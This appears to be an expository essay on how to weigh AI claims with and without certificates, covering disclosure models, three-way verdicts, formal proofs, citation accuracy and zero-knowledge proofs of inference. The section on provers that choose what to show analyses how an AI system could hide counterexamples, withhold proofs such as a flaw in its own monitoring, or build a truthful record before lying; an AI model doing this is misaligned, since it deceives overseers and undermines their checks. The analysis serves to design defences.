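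Smith sets out the mathematics in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. As an illustration, suppose 400 students have grade averages spread evenly from 2 to 4, and 100 of them, chosen at random, have no transcript. Employers cannot tell who these 100 are, and they pay each student according to the grade average they expect. If employers assumed that students who showed no transcript had an average of 2, every student with a transcript would show it. The employers would then be wrong, because only the 100 students without transcripts would show none, and their true average is 3. If employers assumed 3 instead, every student with a transcript below 3 would hide it.

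Employers end up assuming an average of about 2.67 for students who show no transcript. The 100 students whose transcripts show less than that stay silent, and their average is 2.33. The 100 without transcripts average 3, so the two groups together average 2.67, as the employers assumed. Students without transcripts still lose a third of a point on average because others with poor grades can hide among them, but they would lose a full point under extreme scepticism. The loss shrinks as more students lack transcripts.

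AI claims resemble Dye's case more than Grossman's, because many true claims have no proof that anyone could produce. They also fit the more general model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), where evidence has a cost that only the sender knows. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite, and older models with one fixed, known cost are another. In the general model, the cost can also depend on the quality of what is being sold. If the deepest theorems take the most work to write out in Lean, for instance, a missing certificate is weaker evidence against a deep theorem than against a routine one.

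They tested the model on managers' earnings forecasts. Many of these contained bad news, which the classical models without random costs rule out, and the estimated costs varied widely between firms. The cost of a Lean proof probably varies at least as much. It is also falling, which raises c, so a level of trust in uncertified mathematics that is right in 2026 may be too high a few years later.

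### Provers that choose what to show

An AI system that wants people to believe its claims will show every proof it has, but it can still deceive them by hiding bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell that silence from an inconclusive test. Similarly, an AI system that looks for a proof and finds a counterexample can stay silent, and people cannot tell that silence from an inconclusive search.

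Suppose, in the example with c = 0.45, that the system finds counterexamples to 100 of its 200 false claims. An honest system withdraws those claims, which leaves 440 true and 100 false uncertified claims, so belief in each should be 0.81. A system that hides its counterexamples leaves all 200 false claims in place, so belief should be 0.69. A verifier who is unsure whether the system is honest should choose a value in between, so even a suspicion of dishonesty justifies somewhat more doubt.

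A system could also withhold a certificate to get a true claim ignored, such as a report that its own monitoring has a flaw. Suppose it can certify 95% of its true claims but secretly withholds half of those certificates. Then 420 true claims arrive uncertified, along with the 200 false ones, and the warranted belief in an uncertified claim is 0.68. A verifier who still assumes that c = 0.95 will put it at 0.17 and reject hundreds of true claims. Withholding does the most damage to verifiers who rely on certificates, and they can't easily notice it because a withheld proof looks the same as one that was never found.

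If the verifier accepts uncertified claims at 0.69, a system rewarded only for acceptance has no reason to spend computing power on proofs. Even an honest system may then stop supplying them, and the verifier could no longer separate 360 true claims from the rest. Demanding proof can prevent this, but only for claims the system could prove.

### The case for and against accepting only certified claims

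A blanket rule to accept only certified claims is most justified when the prover may be deceptive. The Bayesian calculation relies on an estimate of p, which usually comes from the system's record, and a deceptive system can shape its record. It could tell the truth about a thousand minor matters and then lie about an important one, and the verifier would calculate 0.69 for that claim when the right answer was close to zero. A sound checker can't be exploited this way, because it passes false claims no more often when the prover is deceptive. Zhang and colleagues designed their question-and-answer protocol for this reason to require that the limit on each check's chance of passing a false claim hold however the AI system has steered the conversation up to that point.

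*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) defends a similar rule on different grounds. Jülich argues that in high-stakes matters, an AI system should assert or deny something outright only if it can show a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. A good track record is not enough, because it gives someone who doubts a particular verdict nothing to dispute. A journalist can be held accountable for getting a story wrong, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a chatbot's verdict. Jülich counts public records and official findings as certificates, as well as mathematical proofs, so his rule would permit more claims than one that required Lean code.

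The rule's drawback is that it rejects some true claims. The table below shows the total value of three policies, in units of G, for the 1,000 claims across the two fields of mathematics discussed earlier.

| Policy | L = 0.5G | L = 2G | L = 10G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only certified claims | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Accept everything | 700 | 400 | −1,200 |
| Accept certified claims, and uncertified ones where the field's odds justify it | 700 | 520 | 360 |

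The blanket rule does as well as any policy when accepting a false claim does ten times as much harm as accepting a true one does good. When false claims do little harm, the rule loses almost half the available value. In the middle column, the best policy accepts uncertified claims from the field that Lean covers poorly and rejects them from the field it covers well, because true claims in the poorly covered field seldom have certificates.

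The losses can also be greater for some groups of people than for others. Jülich notes that a certificate rule would abstain more often for groups with sparse or inaccurate records, and that the abstentions may bring delays, extra scrutiny or exclusion. This follows from the formula, because c is lower for these groups and the same rule therefore rejects more of their true claims. He proposes tracking abstentions by group and guaranteeing a quick route to human review.

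The protection against deception is also incomplete. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a system can mislead an overseer by how it frames truthful evidence. A system could certify five real benefits of a plan, leave out its main risk, and still pass every check. The blanket rule makes this worse if the risk is a matter of judgement that nobody can certify, because the overseer would then also reject a warning from anyone else. Jülich would require certificates to record a search for contrary evidence, but he accepts that a completed search doesn't prove there is none, and that his rule doesn't cover influence through selection alone.

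The blanket rule therefore seems right for actions that could do great harm, and for any prover that has a motive to deceive and enough skill to manage its record. But it is a poor rule for deciding what to believe. A verifier can refuse to act on any uncertified claim and still estimate how many are true, which helps it decide which ones to check more closely.

### Verified, rejected and unresolved

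A system that offers only two verdicts could cause much of the excessive doubt about uncertified claims. If it labels everything that fails to pass "rejected", it groups claims shown to be false with claims nobody has settled. A three-way verdict separates them. A claim is verified if a certificate for it passes, rejected if there is a certificate for its opposite, such as a counterexample, and unresolved otherwise.

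Separating refuted claims from unresolved ones changes how much the verifier should believe the unresolved ones. In the running example, suppose the verifier runs its own search and refutes 100 of the 200 false claims. It can then label 360 claims verified, 100 rejected and 540 unresolved. Of the unresolved claims, 440 are true, so the verifier should give each a probability of 0.81. With only two verdicts, it would give all 640 uncertified claims the same label and a probability of 0.69. Running its own search also means the verifier no longer has to trust the AI system to report any counterexamples it finds.

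People can mistake an unresolved claim for a false one or a certified one. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking individual steps of mathematical proofs with Lean, cautions that an inconclusive result does not mean the step is wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, warns that a verifier has not certified a claim just because it tried to refute it and failed, and that the AI that proposed the claim may share the verifier's blind spot.

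A failed certificate also doesn't refute a claim. Besides the three papers that OpenAI withdrew, 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues describe such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. A verifier who treated any flaw in a proof as a refutation would have rejected all 17 results. When a theorem's proof fails, the verifier should usually mark the theorem "unresolved" and be less confident in it than before.

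Jülich makes the third verdict, "undetermined", compulsory. A system can guarantee a certified yes or no in every case only if it has a procedure that can settle every case. Without one, the designer has to issue verdicts without certificates, treat a failure to prove something as a denial, quietly drop the hard cases, or allow the answer "undetermined". A low rate of "undetermined" answers therefore isn't always a good sign. One system may have a low rate because it found more records, and another because it excluded the difficult questions.

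His main example is an imaginary chatbot asked whether a cabinet secretary took bribes for oil leases. The standard it applies requires, among other things, a payment worth at least $500,000. The first records show only that the payment was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official finding links it to the leases, so the chatbot must answer "undetermined". Later a congressional committee finds the link, and better records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The other conditions are also met, so the chatbot may now assert corruption. To deny it, the chatbot would need evidence ruling out every act and payment that could count, which is much harder to get. A citizen can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold, since no proof can settle what it should be.

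Each "undetermined" result must come with a reason. The public evidence may be missing, the certificate may not properly apply to the case, the calculated range may be too wide, the computing budget may have run out, or there may be valid certificates on both sides. These reasons also help with the Bayesian calculation. A search that ran out of computing time after a minute is almost no evidence against a claim, because c was tiny. If a payment would normally leave a bank record, and a thorough search of the right accounts finds none, c was high and belief should drop sharply.

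When a system returns the third verdict, "undetermined", people must still decide what to do. Jülich imagines a benefits office that must rule on a citizen's claim by a legal deadline while the verdict is still "undetermined". The office could escalate the case, presume in the claimant's favour or take a cautious default, and the choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If it treats "undetermined" as "no", it has gone back to two verdicts, and the citizen is denied because a certificate is missing.

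## Systems whose answers carry formal proofs

A designer can avoid most "undetermined" verdicts by limiting an AI system to questions that a published rule settles. Avni and colleagues built their proof-carrying output framework for questions of this kind. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that takes an input x and an answer y, and returns 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. The rule must be decidable, which means that a computer can always work out which of the two it is. An answer then goes through five steps:

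1. The user supplies the input x, which consists of signed documents and multiple-choice selections.
2. The AI system returns an answer y with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
3. An independent validator checks the proof.
4. The person or company relying on the answer records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time.
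5. Only then does that person or company act on the answer. The proof stays private unless there is an audit.

The commitment fixes its contents without revealing them. If the answer later causes problems, nobody can deny having relied on it or substitute a better proof.

Suppose a tax rule charges 20% of income above an allowance of 10,000. A taxpayer's signed form gives an income of 60,000, and the AI system answers that the tax is 10,000. The proof is a short calculation: 60,000 − 10,000 = 50,000, and 20% of 50,000 is 10,000. A system that left out the allowance would answer 12,000. No proof can show that 12,000 complies with the rule, so the validator would reject that answer however well the system explained it.

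If the taxpayer actually earned 80,000, the correct tax is 14,000. The proof for 10,000 still passes, because it establishes only that a tax of 10,000 follows from an income of 60,000. The signature identifies who supplied the income figure but doesn't make it true. If payroll records later reveal the real income, the tax office can use the ledger to prove which figure the taxpayer gave and when.

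Avni and colleagues' guarantee does not cover free prose, the authenticity of inputs, or the correctness of the rule itself. For example, if the law reduces the allowance for high earners and the tax office's programmers forgot to include this, the system will certify the wrong tax for every high earner. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy for false inputs. Outside sources sign the facts that an action depends on, and a fixed policy check then permits or blocks the action. If the employer had to sign the income figure, the system would accept a false figure only if the employer made a mistake or colluded.

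In addition to their tax example, Avni and colleagues built working examples for self-driving cars and for the transparency of recommendations. The rules use either Rocq (a proof assistant like Lean) or signal temporal logic, which can express conditions on measurements over time. For example, a rule might require a car to stay at least 25 metres behind the vehicle ahead for the next ten seconds.

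Since φ is decidable, a validator could compute φ(x, y) without any proof, and for a small tax calculation that would be easier. The record on the ledger is therefore often more useful than the proof, and Avni and colleagues describe it as their main security contribution. Decidability also means that every compliant answer has a proof in principle, so refusing an unproved tax calculation loses little, provided the prover is good at finding proofs. Refusing loses more when no such rule covers the question, such as whether the taxpayer would be better off starting a company.

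### Keeping the part of an answer that passes

A program can check only some of the claims in most language model answers. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs, from semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is right. Koomullil attempts only the first, because the second would require a formal description of the world. Each Lean certificate lists its assumptions. Better mathematical libraries can eventually remove some of these, but five kinds will remain because they rest mainly on the judgement of a model or a person. For example, a certificate may assume that a model has correctly judged whether a passage supports a claim.

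The system uses a language model to split an answer into small claims, each weighted by importance. A model then scores how strongly the retrieved documents support each claim and how strongly they contradict it. Thresholds on these scores determine whether a claim is supported, contradicted, contested (strong evidence on both sides) or unknown (strong evidence on neither). Lean checks that the system applied the thresholds and added up the weights correctly.

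Rejecting the whole answer because of one bad claim would waste the good ones. Koomullil's maximal certifiable residue is the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every constraint. The system releases this set and logs what it dropped. An illustrative medical answer has five claims, with thresholds of 0.70 for support and 0.50 for contradiction:

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status | Outcome |
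|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported | Kept |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported | Dropped |
| Dose frequency | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported | Kept |
| Allergy check finds the drug safe | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted | Dropped |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown | Dropped |

The drug has strong support, but a constraint forbids ordering it without a supported allergy check. A filter that judged each claim separately would have kept the drug. The residue has a weight of 4.0 out of 8.0.

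The example also has a flaw that Lean cannot detect. The released answer gives a dose frequency for a drug that it no longer recommends, because no constraint ties the dose to the drug. The follow-up schedule may be good advice, but it disappears along with the contradicted allergy check. Unless clinicians read the log, they cannot tell which claims were contradicted and which were unknown.

Koomullil tested the contradiction check on HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, after planting contradictions in some of the material. The check caught all of them and blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have released. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of those answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil rewrote some of the hypotheses between runs, so the final run meeting all six is weaker evidence than if they had all been fixed in advance. The false-block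 rate is still useful because few proposals for certificates measure how many good answers they reject.

In another test, Lean checked each action an AI agent working with files was about to take against conditions people had written in advance. The check blocked no legitimate actions and 67% of planted unsafe ones, short of Koomullil's target of 95%. The rest got through because the written conditions did not cover them. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions.

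Koomullil also conjectures that no system can prove that its own confidence scores are calibrated without outside examples whose answers are known. Scores are calibrated if, for instance, events rated at 7% happen about 7% of the time. If the conjecture is right, the system that gave 7% for respiratory infections could at best certify its calibration using past questions, and only by assuming that new questions resemble them.

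### Certificates for negative answers

Security analysts often use solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. If a solver finds a way to attack a system, anyone can try the attack. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a platform that turns such a finding back into inputs for the original program and runs it. Even if every translator and solver were faulty, the run would demonstrate the failure. But when a solver reports that no attack exists, there is nothing to run, and people need some other reason to believe the report.

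The solver can supply a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two true-or-false variables and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Suppose x is false. Condition 1 then makes y true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. Condition 3 then makes y true, which violates condition 4, so no values of x and y satisfy all four conditions. The proof names the conditions each step uses, so a checker can follow the steps without searching. The same method works for proofs of several gigabytes, and the checker itself stays small enough to verify.

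Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write a collection of verified checkers, with nearly 45,000 lines of formal theory and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The first test covered all 3,726 queries that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, sent to the solver z3 while verifying 20 software packages. Two separately written checkers certified 3,710 of them, and a third method certified the other 16. Certifying the queries and checking their translation took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification.

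The second test used a solver for answer-set programming, a way of describing search problems as rules. Of 16,015 runs, 322 used options for which the solver could not write proofs, and 31 others produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the remaining 15,662, so about 2% of runs ended without a certificate. The rate would probably be higher on other programs, because these came from the same families the agents had used as acceptance tests. The 20 packages were also Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves.

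Philipp also found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. The widely used z3 was among the solvers that had reported "no solution" when one existed. Some doubt about an uncertified negative answer is therefore reasonable, even from a reputable solver. But the defects do not show how often such answers are wrong in ordinary use, so we cannot tell from them how much doubt is right.

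Philipp's checkers may reject a correct certificate, so "not certified" means only that the claim is unresolved. The reliability of a passed check still depends on the specifications and on the software around the checker. Philipp seeded 17 defects in that software, such as hidden ways to skip a proof and tests that checked nothing. The tools meant to catch these defects missed 14 of them until Philipp fixed the tools. In the same exercise, the checkers themselves rejected all five forged proofs.

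### How often AI agents can prove true claims

AI agents often fail to produce a certificate even when a proof is within reach. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent must convince a verifier of a true claim, generally within about ten minutes. In one task, the agent claims that no relabelling of their points would make two networks identical. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it was. A capable prover can answer correctly every time if the claim is true but can only guess if it is false, so a long run of correct answers is convincing.

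They tested ten models and ran two of OpenAI's three times each. The average numbers of tasks solved were:

| Type of proof | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate, sent once (36 tasks) | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds of questions (40 tasks) | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean and two other practical formats (24 tasks) | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All 100 tasks | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Every claim in the benchmark was true, so a verifier who treated a failed proof as a refutation would have wrongly rejected about 38 claims from Sol and 59 from Terra. In the notation used for Bayes' rule, c was 0.62 for Sol and 0.41 for Terra on the same claims. A verifier therefore needs to know which prover attempted the proof before deciding how much a failure counts against the claim.

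The agents sometimes found a way to prove a claim but still sent the verifier something it could not accept. In an analysis of one run of the 40 multi-round tasks, Sol found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed, and Terra in seven. Errors in following the protocol or using tools affected 44% of Sol's failed runs and 58% of Terra's.

Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that Sol could solve when given hints and that at least one weaker model failed, so the scores do not estimate how often AI can prove true claims in general. More capable models and longer time limits would presumably raise the scores. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to prove each of their outputs to a verifier. The verifier protects against false answers on every input, but the model succeeds at proving true ones only with high probability over typical inputs.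 True answers to unusual inputs could still go unproved, and an overseer may need the most help with those.

### The falling cost of proofs about software

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make formal verification much cheaper, because a proof checker rejects a language model's mistakes and the model can try again. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported a large test of this idea. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

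Anthropic's work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs to find crashes. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, but there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of 100 bytes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof of it, and Rocq's kernel checked the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes. Within the formal model, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

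The project took a few weeks. Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison somewhat overstates the reduction in effort, because the seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new ones establish only that a program does not fail in certain ways. The few weeks may also have involved a great deal of computing. Still, a result this broad would have been impractical with human labour alone. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No person could read that much, so trust in the results depends on the proof-checking kernel and the specifications.

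Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. In these cases, the failed proof correctly indicated that the program was unsafe. The safety of other programs remains unresolved because Claude found no proof for them. Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program and rely on models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux's behaviour. RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, the design used in most servers and many personal computers. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, apparently the first of its kind to be published. Such work reduces the number of safe programs that lack a certificate.

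Making proofs easier to produce does less to ensure that the specification is right. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results agreed with those of the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. This comparison was necessary because a proof cannot establish that the formal description matches Python as people use it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the model, the assumptions and the specification. In their example, a Claude developer had a model formalise some code and received 16 sets of bug fixes, which were useful but did not establish whether the code was correct.

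### Requiring proofs of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA machines and drones should operate only with a proof, and that computer hardware should run code only with a proof of compliance. They call the rules for physical devices "provable contracts", and further rules would govern who may change them. If terrorists tried to make a virus, the AI that designs molecules and the data centre that runs it would also require proofs of safety, so the plot could fail before it reached a DNA machine.

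They expect that the most powerful deployed systems would usually not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, then turn them into ordinary code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help find gaps in it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported success rates for writing verified code of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and the 123 libraries suggest that AI has since become much better at proofs.

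Much of the disagreement concerns the physical world. In another talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that "provable" should mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, however clever the adversary. But the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. A proof would also need a formal definition of danger and a model that correctly predicts what the sequence does in a living body. Biologists have no such model for arbitrary sequences. Real machines also differ from their descriptions. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change data in neighbouring rows, and a proof that assumes perfect memory does not cover this.

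One reply is that designers don't have to model everything. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but engineers can build programs and proofs together and refuse to use programs that lack proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. This is a strong answer for software, but their own account of nuclear security illustrates its limit. They note that for 15 years the code guarding against unauthorised launches of US missiles was 00000000. Even if the lock had been proved to open only for the right code, anyone who tried eight zeros could have opened it.

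The DNA machine could also use a simpler check than one for danger, making only sequences that are on an approved list or carry a biosafety board's signature. Engineers could realistically prove that its software follows this rule, and secure hardware would make the rule hard to evade. The proof would establish that a sequence has permission, but the board would still have to judge whether it is harmless. A researcher with a new, safe sequence would have to wait for that judgement.

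## Systems that attach citations or proofs of computation

Few answers from AI systems fall under a published rule like a tax office's, so few could carry a formal proof. Chatbots that search the web attach citations instead, and a few systems attach evidence of how the answer was computed. Both kinds of certificate establish less than a formal proof does. A citation links a claim to a written source, and a proof of computation links an output to the program that produced it.

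### What a citation can establish

A citation fully backs a claim only if four conditions hold:

- The source exists.
- It contains the words attributed to it.
- Those words, read in context, support the claim.
- The claim is right.

A program can check whether a source exists and contains a quotation by fetching the page and searching its text. A person or a trained model must judge whether the passage supports a claim. The claim's truth depends on the world, so reading the source more closely won't settle it. For health advice, *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a sound trial in adults may be a poor guide to treating a child.

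*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

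Here is an invented answer about a bridge, with five citations labelled A to E:

| Statement | Citations | What the sources contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | A gives the date. | Yes |
| It is 410 metres long and carries 30,000 vehicles a day. | B, C | B gives the length and C the traffic. | Yes |
| It is the busiest bridge in the county. | D, E | D calls it "one of the busiest". E is about another bridge. | No |
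| The new bypass will halve its traffic. | None | | No |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. A, B and C count towards precision but D and E do not, so precision is 60%. A system could raise its recall by attaching every page it found to every statement, but its precision would fall sharply.

Neither score measures truth, so both stay the same if the bridge opened in 1931 and source A has the date wrong. The prediction about the bypass lowers recall even if it is correct and follows from sensible reasoning about local traffic.

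### Training a model to quote its sources

Training with verified quotes goes back to GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite's software sent the user's question to Google and gave the model text from the top results. The model then wrote a short answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. As the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared on the page, so every quotation was exact.

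Paid raters compared pairs of answers. They also judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). Menick and colleagues trained a smaller model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict these judgements. They used its scores as a reward in training the larger model and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers.

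Raters judged answers from the best versions of GopherCite both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. Human annotators' reference answers and evidence reached 83.5% on the factual set. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the roughly 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest, its figures rose to about 90% and 80% on the questions it still answered.

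But the training did not make GopherCite more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Menick and colleagues explain that a supported answer may simply repeat a claim from a document, perhaps one about a fictional world. The scoring model received only the chosen quotation, so its score could not reflect a caveat in the next sentence of the page. GopherCite also wrote its answer before its quotation, and the method does not guarantee that the answer was based on the quotation.

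### How often citations support their claims

Invented sources are now fairly rare and easy to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, most of them now old, and found that 3 to 13% of the links the systems cited had probably never existed. The study counted a dead link as invented if a public web archive had no copy of the page. When three newer models could use a link-checking program, confirmed dead links fell to under 1%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and estimated that 1 to 2% of links were invented.

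An exact quotation can still mislead when a system takes it out of context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside research systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a report. They checked whether the full document supported each extracted passage as it stood. It did not for 3.8% of passages in one system and 6.4% in another.

Citations fail most often because the cited page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports. The frontier models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77% of the time. More searching lowered the rate of support. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58%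 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures probably understate how well the models cite. A judging model marked uncertain cases as unsupported, and Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. Automatic judges also make mistakes. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), an early automatic scorer matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The mismatches were partly due to its inability to detect partial support.

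Citation failure rates also depend on whether they are measured per statement or per answer. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The second figure is more relevant to a patient who acts on a whole answer.

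*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes another problem, called smoothing, that checking citations one at a time can miss. A report draws a conclusion from many sources that each support part of it, but the conclusion is stronger than the sources together warrant. For example, one report concluded that an image-generation method looked more promising than its main rival. A paper it cited found that people preferred the method's pictures, but also included a benchmark on which the method scored lower.

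To detect this, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search all of a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. Across four sets of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna materially overstated 23 to 32% of their conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45 to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85 to 93%. Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

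### Supported claims with missing citations

AI systems often find good support for a claim and fail to cite it, so poor citation scores do not mean that the claims are equally poor. In the conversations studied in *Characterizing Web Search*, the attached citation supported only 30 to 46% of claims. Other pages cited in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20% had no support in anything the system had retrieved.

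ChatGPT's claims had an average factuality score of 3.47 when an attached citation supported them, 3.33 when only uncited search results did, and 2.84 when nothing in the search did. A model assigned these scores, so small differences may mean little. Still, the scores suggest that a missing citation is weak evidence against a claim when the system found support for it, and stronger evidence when it did not. Readers usually cannot tell which happened, because the answer does not show the uncited results.

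Hirsch and colleagues traced such failures in AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. About 85% of the citation errors in its final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. That agent invented the claim in only 31% of its errors. In the rest, the sentence was faithful to the notes the agent had received, but its citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes had none. So about 58% of all the errors were claims that the system had grounds for but failed to certify. This figure is rough because the notes could be wrong and the study's automatic method agreed with human labels on only 76% of test sentences.

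These are likely to lead to false rejections, but they are easier to prevent than most. Telling the assembling agent to avoid uncited material, and giving it extracts from sources instead of another agent's notes, raised citation recall by about five percentage points with no loss of quality. But that instruction can also raise recall by making the agent leave out true claims.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

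A company that sells access to a large model could quietly answer some questions with a smaller, cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, which in this case is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a system that works in four steps:

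1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which stay private.
2. An auditor supplies an input. The company runs the model, which processes the input in a series of layers, and commits to the numbers that leave each layer.
3. For each layer, the company proves that the committed weights turn the numbers going in into the numbers coming out.
4. The auditor checks every proof, and checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment.

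Most of a layer's computation is multiplication and addition, which suit protocols such as sum-check. For other operations, such as exponentials, the prover looks values up in a fixed table. The auditor learns nothing about the weights, but the company still sees the user's question.

Proving a model's computation takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for zkLLM, an earlier system. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives newer timings for a text of 512 tokens (word fragments).

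| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (Wang) | 124 million | About 14 minutes on one GPU, or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs | Milliseconds to seconds for each part |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

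The hardware differs between systems, and some of the times are estimates. Wang projected the NanoZK times from smaller tests on a CPU, and Liang and colleagues added up timings for the main operations without proving a model end to end.

A long answer could take much longer to prove, because a language model runs once for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation in which proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model takes 18 days. That estimate is probably far too high. A model can process a finished text in a single pass, as in Liang and colleagues' test, so the prover does not have to start again for each token.

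One faster method, the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI*, commits to all the model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds. It then reveals only the values along a path through the network, which covers a small part of the computation. The auditor can check them in 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

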